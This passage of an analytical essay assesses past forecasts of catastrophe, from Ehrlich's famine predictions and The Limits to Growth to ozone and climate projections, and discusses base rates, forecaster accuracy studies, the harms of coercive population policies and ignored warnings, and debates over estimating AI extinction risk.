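| The Paddocks and Ehrlich, 1967–68: mass famine | 1975–1980 | Population growth compared with harvest growth | Did not come true |
| Wald's Harvard colleague, 1969: a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war each year | No date | Unknown | Unsettled; peace until 2026 had a chance of about one in three |
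| Wald, 1970: civilisation ends unless people act at once | 1985–2000 | Exponential curves without stated limits | Did not come true if his Chicago demands are the condition; otherwise too vague to judge |
| Life magazine, 1970: city dwellers need gas masks | 1980 | Not given | Did not come true |
| Watt, 1970: about 6 °C colder | 2000 | Recent trend | Did not come true |
| Meadows and colleagues, 1972: growth ends, probably in a sudden decline, if trends continue | 2072 | Computer model | Not yet due |
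| Sawyer, 1972: 0.6 °C warmer | 2000 | Physics of carbon dioxide | Came true, within about 0.1 °C |
| Molina and Rowland, 1974: CFCs damage the ozone layer | No date | Chemistry | Came true in part; governments then banned CFCs |
| Ehrlich, 1980: five metals become more expensive | 1990 | Growing demand for limited deposits | Did not come true |

### Trends and what slows them

Von Foerster's equation is the clearest case of a trend extended too far, although the trend was real and very old. According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, the human population's growth rate tended to rise with its size over about 12,000 years. Bongaarts (2009), in *Human population growth and the demographic transition*, calls the demographic change since 1950 unprecedentedly rapid, and a curve fitted to earlier data could not predict a change that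 had no precedent.

Higher prices slowed the growth in demand for copper, and crop research raised harvests. The New England Skeptical Society's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) argues that any trend looks frightening if you extend it far enough, but that technology often changes the trend before it gets that far.

This explains Ehrlich's famine forecast less well than it seems to. As Wald acknowledged in Chicago, food supplies had been growing slightly faster than population, and extending that trend would have produced a correct forecast. Lam (2025) finds in *The Next 2 Billion* that food production has grown faster than population in every region over the past 60 years. Ehrlich was wrong because he treated the bad harvests of 1965 and 1966 as part of a lasting decline.

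Sawyer also relied on a trend. He assumed that carbon dioxide would keep building up in the air, and it did. Unlike using copper, emitting carbon dioxide did not become more expensive as the gas accumulated. Extending a trend is reasonable when nothing acts to slow it, and forecasters in 1970 could have asked whether that was true of the trends they used.

### Stocks that were not fixed

Some forecasts treated known reserves of copper or oil as all there was, and the dates they gave for exhaustion passed without the resources running out. Human Progress' *Predictions of the End of the World, Redux* (2025) repeats the economists' objection that the Club of Rome's model ignored prices, and concludes that no prediction of resource depletion since the 1970s has come true.

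Hubbert's earlier forecast fits this explanation poorly, because he too assumed a fixed total and his forecast held for nearly forty years. A forecaster can therefore treat a stock as fixed and still be right for decades if the technology that enlarges it arrives slowly.

The supply of farmland really was nearly fixed, but the forecast of shortages still failed because farmers now get much more grain from each field, so each person needs far less land. *The Limits to Growth* predicted "desperate land shortages" by 2000 on the condition that each person would go on needing the same area. Human Progress mocks the prediction but leaves out that condition.

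The atmosphere is also a fixed stock, in the sense that higher prices cannot enlarge it, and Molina, Rowland and Sawyer were right to treat it as one.

### People, physics and chemistry

Forecasts based on physics and chemistry ought to do better than forecasts of human behaviour, because people can read a forecast and change their plans. The climate projections support this up to a point, but they also relied on assumptions about future emissions, which "depend on human societal behavior, not physical systems" (RealClimate, 2019). In eight of the 17 projections that Hausfather and colleagues tested, the assumed heating was significantly stronger or weaker than the real heating. More of the 17 passed once the researchers allowed for such differences, including a 1977 projection by Nordhaus, Forrester's critic, that had predicted too much warming.

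Rasool and Schneider's 1971 projection failed even though it was based on physics. Some of the other projections were accurate by luck. Hausfather and colleagues point out that several modellers of the 1970s assumed the air would warm at once, although the oceans delay warming, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. The first mistake made their projections too warm and the second made them too cool, so the projected temperatures were about right.

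Some forecasts of behaviour also held. The UN's population forecast was still close after 42 years, because family size usually changes over decades and the age of the population is known in advance. Governments can change course much faster. Richard Stolarski, a NASA scientist who helped model a world without a CFC ban, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Montreal Protocol to work so well and had been "pretty naive about the politics".

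### Dates too near for the mechanism

Ehrlich expected population growth to cause mass starvation within about ten years. But if food per person falls by 0.5 per cent a year, it is only 5 per cent lower after ten years and takes about 45 years to fall by a fifth. India's harvest fell by almost a fifth in one crop year, 1965–66, and imports prevented a famine. A slow decline would have made the next drought more dangerous, but it could hardly have killed hundreds of millions of people by 1980.

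Later dates would not have made the failed forecasts correct. Ehrlich moved his date into the 1980s and was wrong again. Von Foerster allowed 66 years, which did not help, and Watt's prediction of cooling has become more wrong with time. But Hubbert gave a date only 9 to 14 years ahead and was right about the peak.

Supporters of Ehrlich still tend to treat the timing of his predictions as a minor detail. The New England Skeptical Society quotes Paul Murtaugh, who wrote in 2015 that population obviously cannot grow forever on a finite planet, and that the only uncertainty was the "timing and severity" of the correction. The society replies that this is true but trivial. Ehrlich became famous for predicting how soon famines would come and how many people they would kill, not for pointing out that the earth is finite.

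### Certainty where a probability would do

Ehrlich's doubts about the new crops justified serious concern, but not his claim that mass famine would happen in the 1970s whatever anyone did. If he had put the chance at one in five, few people would now call him wrong. Snow made the same mistake when he claimed "certainty" about nuclear weapons, while the estimate of 2 per cent a year is still plausible.

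Publishers could make a forecast sound more certain than the book itself did. Meadows and colleagues wrote in *The Limits to Growth* that none of their computer outputs was a prediction. But according to Human Progress, the jacket of the first edition described a ruined world and added, "This is the world that the computer forecasts."

Whether a forecast was stated confidently or as a probability does not by itself explain whether it held. Von Foerster and his co-authors were confident that technology would keep people fed, and so far it has. Moynihan stated his forecast as a probability, but his estimate of a less than 50-50 chance of surviving until 1980 was probably much too low.

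Overstating the danger of famine also made harsh remedies seem more reasonable. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* says that his emphasis on population influenced oppressive policies, and Air & Space/Smithsonian's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* goes further, blaming *The Population Bomb* for a wave of repression around the world. In 1976–77 Indian officials sterilised about eight million people, many of them under pressure. Ehrlich had recommended forced sterilisation in India, but foreign pressure on the country predated his book, which is better described as adding to a movement than starting one. *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* reports that President Johnson sent wheat in 1966 on condition that India speed up its already vigorous family planning campaign.

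### Leaving one's own field

Ehrlich studied butterflies, Wald studied the eye, and Snow was best known as a novelist, but some demographers objected to such forecasts. *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* describes how the demographer Ansley Coale criticised the argument of *The Population Bomb* in his 1968 presidential address to the Population Association of America. Coale said that even a population half or three-quarters the size of America's could ruin the country's water and air if nobody controlled what it discharged. He and like-minded demographers preferred direct regulation of pollution, which governments later largely adopted.

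Yet William Paddock, an agronomist, forecast famine within his own field, as did the fertiliser specialist and the crop forecaster whom Ehrlich quoted on India. Demographers were divided. Kingsley Davis, who had correctly predicted in 1963 that people would choose to have fewer children, later joined the board of Ehrlich's campaign group, Zero Population Growth.

Outsiders could also be right. Rowland had spent most of his career on the chemistry of radioactive atoms and was new to atmospheric science when he and Molina began studying CFCs. It helped that other laboratories could check each reaction they proposed. Nobody could run a similar check on Ehrlich's claim that farmers would fail to raise their yields in time, and the people best placed to judge that claim disagreed with it.

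### Did the warnings prevent the disasters?

When a predicted disaster does not happen, the forecaster can say that people heeded the warning. The New England Skeptical Society compares such cases to the year 2000 computer bug, which caused little trouble because programmers had spent years fixing it. People seldom get credit for preventing a disaster because hardly anyone notices one that was prevented. But forecasters can also make this argument when their predictions were simply wrong.

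Three tests help to show whether a forecast failed because people acted on its warning, rather than because it was wrong. The remedy must have started after the warning, the people who introduced it must have cited the warning as a reason, and the harm must have been likely without the remedy.

| | Remedy came after the warning | Its authors cited the warning | Harm likely without it |
|---|---|---|---|
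| Ozone loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smog in rich countries | Mostly | They cited medical evidence, not the predictions of gas masks | Yes, though less than the most dramatic forecasts |
| Mass famine | No, crop breeding began in the 1940s | No | Yes, some of it |

The ozone warning passes all three tests. It came four years before the American ban on most CFC sprays and 13 years before the Montreal Protocol. The protocol's preamble repeats the chemists' central claim, that emissions of certain substances can significantly deplete the ozone layer. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) found in *What would have happened to the ozone layer* that with uncontrolled growth in CFCs, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics would have collapsed to almost nothing between 2053 and 2058. By 2060 the sunburning radiation in a northern summer would have more than doubled. Even if governments would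 otherwise have acted before then, they gained a lot by acting in 1987.

The case of smog is less clear-cut. Britain passed a clean air law in 1956, after the London smog had killed thousands, and California was regulating car exhaust before Life printed its forecast about gas masks. The strict American law of December 1970 did follow years of warnings, and Senator Muskie defended it by citing the effects of ordinary pollution on health. Human Progress credits filters and unleaded petrol, but few companies would have paid for filters if the law had not required them. The doctors who warned of illness and early death therefore have a good claim to have helped prevent some of it, and a much stronger one than whoever predicted gas masks.

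Ehrlich made the same claim about famine, telling Voice of America in 2006 that measures people adopted when "me and others" raised the issue had reduced the number of large famines. But work on high-yielding crops began before he published *The Population Bomb* in 1968. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) traces the first high-yielding rice to crosses made in 1962 and reports that Borlaug took short-stemmed wheat to India in 1963.

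Ehrlich's claim has some support because it includes the words "and others", and fear of famine did help to pay for the research. Gollin and colleagues say that the research's backers had humanitarian motives and also feared that hungry farmers in Asia and Latin America would turn to revolution. But the public warnings came too late to have started the work. Kovarik names two bestsellers of 1948, William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet*, as influences on the Ehrlichs, but Borlaug had joined the wheat programme in Mexico four years earlier.

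Famine partly passes the third test. Gollin and colleagues compared crops that received new varieties early with crops that received them late or never. They estimate that the new varieties raised yields in developing countries by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010, and that a ten-year delay would have cut average incomes there by 17 per cent in 2010. The delay would also have left those countries with 223 million more people, because families had fewer children as they became richer. This contradicts the Malthusian idea that more food only leads to more people. A study of more than 600,000 children in 37 countries, reported by Medical Xpress (2020), found that by 2000 the new crops were preventing 3 to 6 million infant deaths a year.

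Some of this benefit might have come from other sources, such as more imports or more farmland. Evenson and Gollin, quoted in Mantell (2003), could not see what alternative would have met so many people's needs with less environmental damage. Ehrlich was therefore right that Asia needed much more food, but the breeders had seen the same problem and were already solving it.

The warnings more plausibly slowed population growth. By 1976, forty countries with 58 per cent of the world's people had policies to reduce fertility, and some economists think these policies were central to its decline. Others give more weight to schooling, incomes and child survival. India's programme dates from 1952, so these policies also began before the famous books, though the books probably helped them spread.

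*The Limits to Growth* cannot be defended as a warning that people heeded, because they did not adopt its remedy. Sicco Mansholt, a Dutch politician who read a draft and became president of the European Commission in 1972, wanted heavy taxes on inessential goods and a "strong reduction" in material consumption per head. Governments went on pursuing growth, according to Human Progress's account of his campaign, and the world economy is now several times larger than it was in 1972.

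### The optimists' record

Optimists of the time also made many poor forecasts, which suggests that pessimism alone does not explain the failures. The best test is *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, a research group, and his colleague Anthony Wiener. The book lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel of experts to rate each one, and the panel judged fewer than half to be good forecasts that came true in time.

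In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) estimates that about 45 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's hundred "very likely" innovations came true. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on which the list was based. They may not have meant that 90 to 95 of the hundred would happen, and elsewhere they denied trying to predict anything in particular. Muehlhauser found a clue to their meaning in a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". At the top of that range, the odds are five to one in favour, a probability of about 83 per cent. Anything on the "very likely" list should have been more probable than that, so at least 83 of the hundred should have come true.

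The forecasts that the panel rated highly included cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business and satellite broadcasts to the home. It gave its lowest ratings to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence. Albright found that forecasts about computers and communication did better than those in other fields. Engineers had been making electronic components smaller and cheaper for years and kept doing so until at least 2000, so forecasters could safely extend this trend too.

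Julian Simon's forecasts held up better, partly because they were less specific. Retro Report quotes his view that "humanity's condition will improve in just about every material way". Life expectancy, child survival and food per head have improved since he began to argue this, and poverty has fallen sharply. But the statement has no date and "just about" leaves room for exceptions, so it is nearly as hard to refute as Wald's. Simon also won his bet with Ehrlich, which did set a date and a price, but he was lucky in the decade it covered.

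Comparing Kahn and Wiener's 45 per cent success rate with the pessimists' failures is an unfair test of who forecast better, because thousands of companies were trying to build better computers and nobody was trying to cause a famine. Civilisations also rarely collapse in any given thirty years. Both groups were far more confident than they had reason to be. On food and metals, though, the optimists did have the better theory, because they expected people to respond to shortages.

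### How the forecasters responded

Ehrlich usually stood by the warning but not its date. In the 2015 interview about his career, he recalled saying that he would bet on England not existing in 2000. He conceded that England did exist then, "but that was only 14 years ago", and said timing meant something different to an ecologist. Writing on Econlib (2015), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that if everyone could use this excuse, nobody could ever be wrong. In the comments, another economist, Don Boudreaux, questioned whether the excuse could apply to a prediction that named a specific year.

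Ehrlich named several specific decades in his forecasts. An error of thirty years may look small to ecologists, who study changes that take centuries, but working on that timescale is also a reason to avoid naming a decade. He told Retro Report that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today", and in 2018 he called the collapse of civilisation a "near certainty" within decades.

In the Voice of America interview, he also redefined the great famine, saying it had become a "dispersed famine" in which 10 to 15 million people a year died for lack of an adequate diet, or hundreds of millions since 1968. The total may well be right, but he had forecast a rise in the death rate, which fell instead.

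The Paddocks reissued *Famine—1975!* in 1976 as *Time of Famines*, without a year in the title. Stephen Schneider, by contrast, found the errors in the cooling calculation in his 1971 paper himself and published a correction within four years. He spent much of the rest of his career warning about global warming, and his critics kept reminding him of the paper.

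## What the record implies for later warnings

People who doubt a new warning of disaster often point to the old ones. Their argument has three steps:

1. Past forecasts of collapse failed.
2. The new warning is a forecast of the same kind.
3. So the new warning will probably fail too.

The first premise of this argument is only partly true and the second is often false, although the reasoning itself is sensible. Insurers reason in much the same way when they charge more to drivers who have had accidents. Even if every earlier warning had been wrong, a new one would still have some chance of being right.

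When Ehrlich again forecast the collapse of civilisation in 2018, the New England Skeptical Society called his earlier failure a cause for scepticism, since he might be relying on the same false premises, but said that it did not make him wrong this time. Its article then checked some of his evidence. Ehrlich said that toxic chemicals were making children less intelligent, whereas average scores in IQ tests had been rising by about three points a decade. (The rise has stalled or reversed in several rich countries, though nobody has shown that chemicals are the cause.)

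### Who compiled the lists

Of the thirteen forecasts in the earlier comparison, six did not come true, four came true at least in part, and three are untested, unsettled or not yet due. A list of failed predictions would leave out those four.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that writers who think long-range forecasting is possible and those who think it is hopeless both rely on a few examples, either forecasts that look prescient or ones that failed badly. He looked for reviews of large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned one himself, but learned little from them. A 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000 was easy to check, and was about 3 per cent too high. But nobody can score a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 without deciding what counts as reliable.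 Few forecasters had said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple alternative, such as assuming that a trend would continue, to compare the forecasts with. The failure rate of long-range warnings is therefore unknown.

### Which warnings belong together

A reference class is the group of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to turn out a certain way. Every warning belongs to many such groups. Project Syndicate's *Apocalypse Not Now* groups the supposed Mayan prophecy of 2012 with the year 2000 computer bug and the fear that a particle accelerator near Geneva would create a black hole that would swallow the earth. The world survived all three, but they have little else in common. The Mayan prophecy was a misreading of a calendar, while the computer bug was a real software fault.

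How seriously to take a new warning can depend on which group of past predictions it is compared with. Suppose a chemist warns that a new gas is damaging the atmosphere. Two of the four forecasts about air and climate in the earlier comparison came true at least in part, which suggests taking the chemist seriously. But all 48 of the expired climate predictions that Rode and Fischbeck counted were wrong, which suggests doubting the warning.

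Forecasts are better grouped by what could make them fail. A warning that copper will run out belongs with the resource forecasts of the 1970s, because higher prices would again ease the shortage. Prices do not limit the build-up of a gas in the air, so a warning about such a gas belongs with Molina and Rowland's.

Human Progress applies the record to degrowth, a movement that wants rich countries to shrink their economies, and calls its message "virtually identical" to the Club of Rome's. The comparison works well against claims that growth must soon end for lack of materials, but less well against concern about the climate, since several forecasts of warming were accurate. On climate, the record is more useful as evidence about which remedies work. Human Progress does not deny that carbon dioxide emissions should fall to zero, but argues that this will take new technology, which a shrinking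 economy would be less able to develop. It points out that the shutdowns of 2020 cut emissions by only 7 per cent.

### What survivors can observe

As Rode and Fischbeck pointed out, if a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so a list of such forecasts can't show how dangerous the world has been.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) raised a similar problem about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists estimate the risk of these events from how often they have happened. But people can only live on a planet where no such event has killed everyone, so the past looks safer than it was. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that such estimates are systematically too low for catastrophes that would leave no observers.

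Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that people's inability to find a fatal catastrophe in their own past makes essentially no difference to how they should estimate the risk. He imagines Jack, who lives on an earth threatened by supervolcanoes, and Jill, who has studied the same earth from Mars. Jill could have found that a fatal eruption had occurred and Jack could not, but Thomas thinks they should reach the same estimate. If every eruption were fatal, Jack could only find a past without eruptions, but his being alive after many generations would itself be evidence that eruptions are rare.

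Suppose the yearly chance of extinction from some danger is either 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and that the two seem equally likely at first. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 0.004 per cent at the higher rate and 90 per cent at the lower, so after surviving that long, the odds are about 21,000 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. After 100 years the odds are only 2.7 to 1, and after ten years they are 1.1 to 1. If survivors had to ignore their own survival, the odds would stay even.

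Thomas's view is more convincing, because survival can be much more likely under one theory than another even if nobody could have observed the alternative. Philosophers still disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence. But even if Thomas is right, a long history without extinction is reassuring only about old dangers such as asteroids, and provides very little evidence about the risk from a technology that is ten years old.

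### How large the discount should be

Suppose that somebody has found the right reference class and that every warning in it failed. A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next one will come true as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of past warnings and s is the number that came true. Rode and Fischbeck's 48 failures give 1/50, or 2 per cent. They are not really 48 separate tests, however, because some of the forecasters repeated themselves. If they are worth only ten separate tests, the estimate is 1/12, or about 8 per cent.

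The last column of the table adds evidence for the new warning, in the form of a hypothetical finding that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, this finding multiplies the odds that the danger is real by ten.

| Separate past warnings, all failures | Chance from the record alone | Chance after the new finding |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2% | 17% |
| 10 | 8% | 48% |
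| 3 | 20% | 71% |

Laplace's rule favours warnings, because it gives them a 50 per cent chance of proving right when there are no past cases. A reader who starts with a lower probability will also reach a lower estimate from the same record. But new evidence counts as well as the record, and if it is strong it can outweigh a long list of failures.

A forecaster's bad record is a reason to ignore that person's confidence and judge the danger on the other evidence. Ehrlich's failed forecast of famine in the 1970s makes his later forecasts worth little as evidence, but his predicting a famine does not make one less likely.

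### What studies of forecasters found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided the problem of selective lists by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. From the 1980s he asked some 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and other experts to forecast elections, economies and wars, mostly within five years. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) puts the total at about 28,000 predictions. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000, probably because many questions had three possible answers, each with its own probability. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same.

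Tetlock called the less accurate experts hedgehogs, after an old saying that the hedgehog knows one big thing. They applied a single idea to many subjects and often called events certain or impossible. The more accurate experts, whom he called foxes, drew on many ideas and were less sure of themselves. Ehrlich and Julian Simon, who won their bet, both resemble hedgehogs.

A few of Tetlock's questions looked much further ahead. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups, 13 people and then 34, whether particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last answers came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored each forecast as

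(f − x)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| False alarms among nuclear forecasts above 50% | 23% | 45% |
| Average score on borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons predicted clearly better than the others on their own subject, even 25 years ahead, but specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. This is probably because a country needs certain technology and motives to build a bomb, so an expert knows what to look for, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) accept this explanation in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators. They also calculate that a government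 acting whenever the specialists gave a country at least a 30 per cent chance of getting the bomb would have caught 82 per cent of the new nuclear powers within five years, with false alarms for 4 per cent of the other countries.

These results come from quick answers by 15 nuclear specialists to questions that Tetlock and colleagues chose because the answers change slowly. They show that useful long-range forecasts are possible, but not that they are common.

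In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11 per cent that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, or a little under 0.5 per cent a year. The others gave 18 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. A forecaster's good record on a rare disaster may mean only that the disaster has not happened yet.

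Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well ordinary thoughtful people had predicted the future. In 2022 he asked a research group, Arb, to score predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories rather than their accuracy. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the share of correct predictions at least 30 years ahead as 44 per cent for Asimov, 47 per cent for Clarke and 32 per cent for Heinlein. Those figures exclude ambiguous cases and near misses, and counting these as failures lowers the shares to 35, 40 and 28 per cent. Most of the predictions also had no date, so Arb had to supply one. Karnofsky's "fine" is fair if it means better than useless, but predictions about telephones and space travel are a weak guide to the reliability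 of forecasts of catastrophe.

The largest study of forecasts about catastrophe began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters. They answered 172 questions about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI), some about events as far ahead as 2100. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the answers to 38 of the questions were known by mid-2025.

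Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individuals did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The specialists' median forecast was that machines would remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the true figure was about 10,000.

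### The harm a false alarm can do

Project Syndicate complains that imaginary disasters waste money and scientists' time. The population forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s did much more harm by helping governments justify force.

India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency in June 1975 and suspended civil liberties. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation his personal campaign. Officials set quotas, and some withheld pay from teachers who did not bring in enough people. In November 1976 police surrounded the village of Uttawar, south of Delhi, and took the men away for vasectomies. Eight million sterilisations were carried out in 1976–77, about three times the previous year's total. An official inquiry later recorded over 1,700 deaths connected with the operations. Voters removed the government in March 1977.

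*Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* says the Ehrlichs' work encouraged both India's sterilisation campaign and China's one-child policy, but gives no evidence for either claim. In India the link to Ehrlich himself is weak, since the government was paying people to be sterilised before he wrote *The Population Bomb*. There is a stronger link to the wider alarm about population and the foreign pressure that came with it. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, praised India's efforts when he visited in November 1976. India's own ministers had also become impatient. Karan Singh, the health minister, told a United Nations conference in 1974 that development was the best contraceptive, but in April 1976 he announced that India could not wait for education and economic growth to lower the birth rate.

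China's policy has a more direct connection with *The Limits to Growth*, which the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces in *Just One Child* (2008). Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist, attended a conference on control engineering in Helsinki in 1978, where he learned that Europeans influenced by the Club of Rome were applying the mathematics of control systems to population. At home, he and his colleagues projected China's population a century ahead. If women kept having three children each, it would pass four billion by 2080. If they had only one from 1985, it would peak at just over one billion in about 2004, then fall below 400 million. Song's team thought the ideal population was 650 to 700 million.

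The projections treated family size as something the government could set, and left out the possibility that couples would choose to have fewer children, as they were already doing in South Korea and Thailand. Greenhalgh argues that the figures persuaded China's leaders that nothing milder than a one-child limit would work. Other scholars think she overstates Song's influence, because several provinces were already rewarding one-child families in 1979, before he published. He probably helped to harden a policy that the leaders already favoured. In 1983, doctors sterilised more than 20 million people, many against their will.

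Human Progress says that Western "doomsayers" pressured India and China into harsh policies. This is partly true of India, which depended on foreign aid, but Western governments had little influence over China, and Song sought out the idea himself.

In both countries, officials treated a projection as a certainty and forced on people a remedy that harmed them whether or not the forecast was right.

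### When people ignore a warning

Fear of raising a false alarm can also lead to deaths. In October 1985 Colombian geologists issued a map showing that an eruption of the Nevado del Ruiz volcano could send mudflows through the town of Armero. A mudflow had killed about a thousand people there in 1845. Some politicians accused the scientists of scaremongering, and officials hesitated to order an evacuation that might prove unnecessary.

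The volcano erupted on the night of 13 November. The mud took more than two hours to reach Armero, long enough for people to walk to higher ground, but most of them never received a clear order to leave. About 23,000 people died, most of them in the town. The volcanologist Barry Voight, who studied the disaster, concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to risk an early evacuation or a false alarm. An evacuation with only a one in ten chance of saving 20,000 people would still save 2,000 on average, so ordering one would have been reasonable even if nine in ten such evacuations proved unnecessary.

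When people act on a warning, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether they needed to. Project Syndicate calls the alarm about the year 2000 bug a con, or at least a serious mistake, and says it cost the United States an estimated $300 billion. Italy and Russia spent far less on repairs and also had few failures, so some of the money was probably wasted. But programmers found and fixed real errors, and nobody could have known beforehand which ones would be harmless.

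### Warnings about AI

The argument from past failures also comes up in debates about AI, which some researchers think could cause human extinction. Karnofsky wrote his review partly to answer people who reject forecasts of very powerful AI because past thinkers predicted the future so badly. He argued that even a forecast from someone with Heinlein's record would deserve attention when so much is at stake.

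The Forecasting Research Institute later asked 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI to debate it. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Failed forecasts from the 1970s alone can't justify so low a figure, because by Laplace's rule 48 failures in a row still leave a chance of about 2 per cent. The sceptics need other reasons, such as confidence that people would notice the danger in time. To get from 2 to 20 per cent, the worried group needs evidence about twelve times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't.

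Ehrlich went wrong partly because he underestimated how quickly crop breeding would improve. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made a similar mistake about AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Specialists had given this outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Unexpectedly fast progress was good news in crop breeding, but it is less reassuring in AI because AI is itself the suspected danger.

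The superforecasters were generally less worried about AI than the specialists and underestimated its progress more. But across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimate of any long-term risk.
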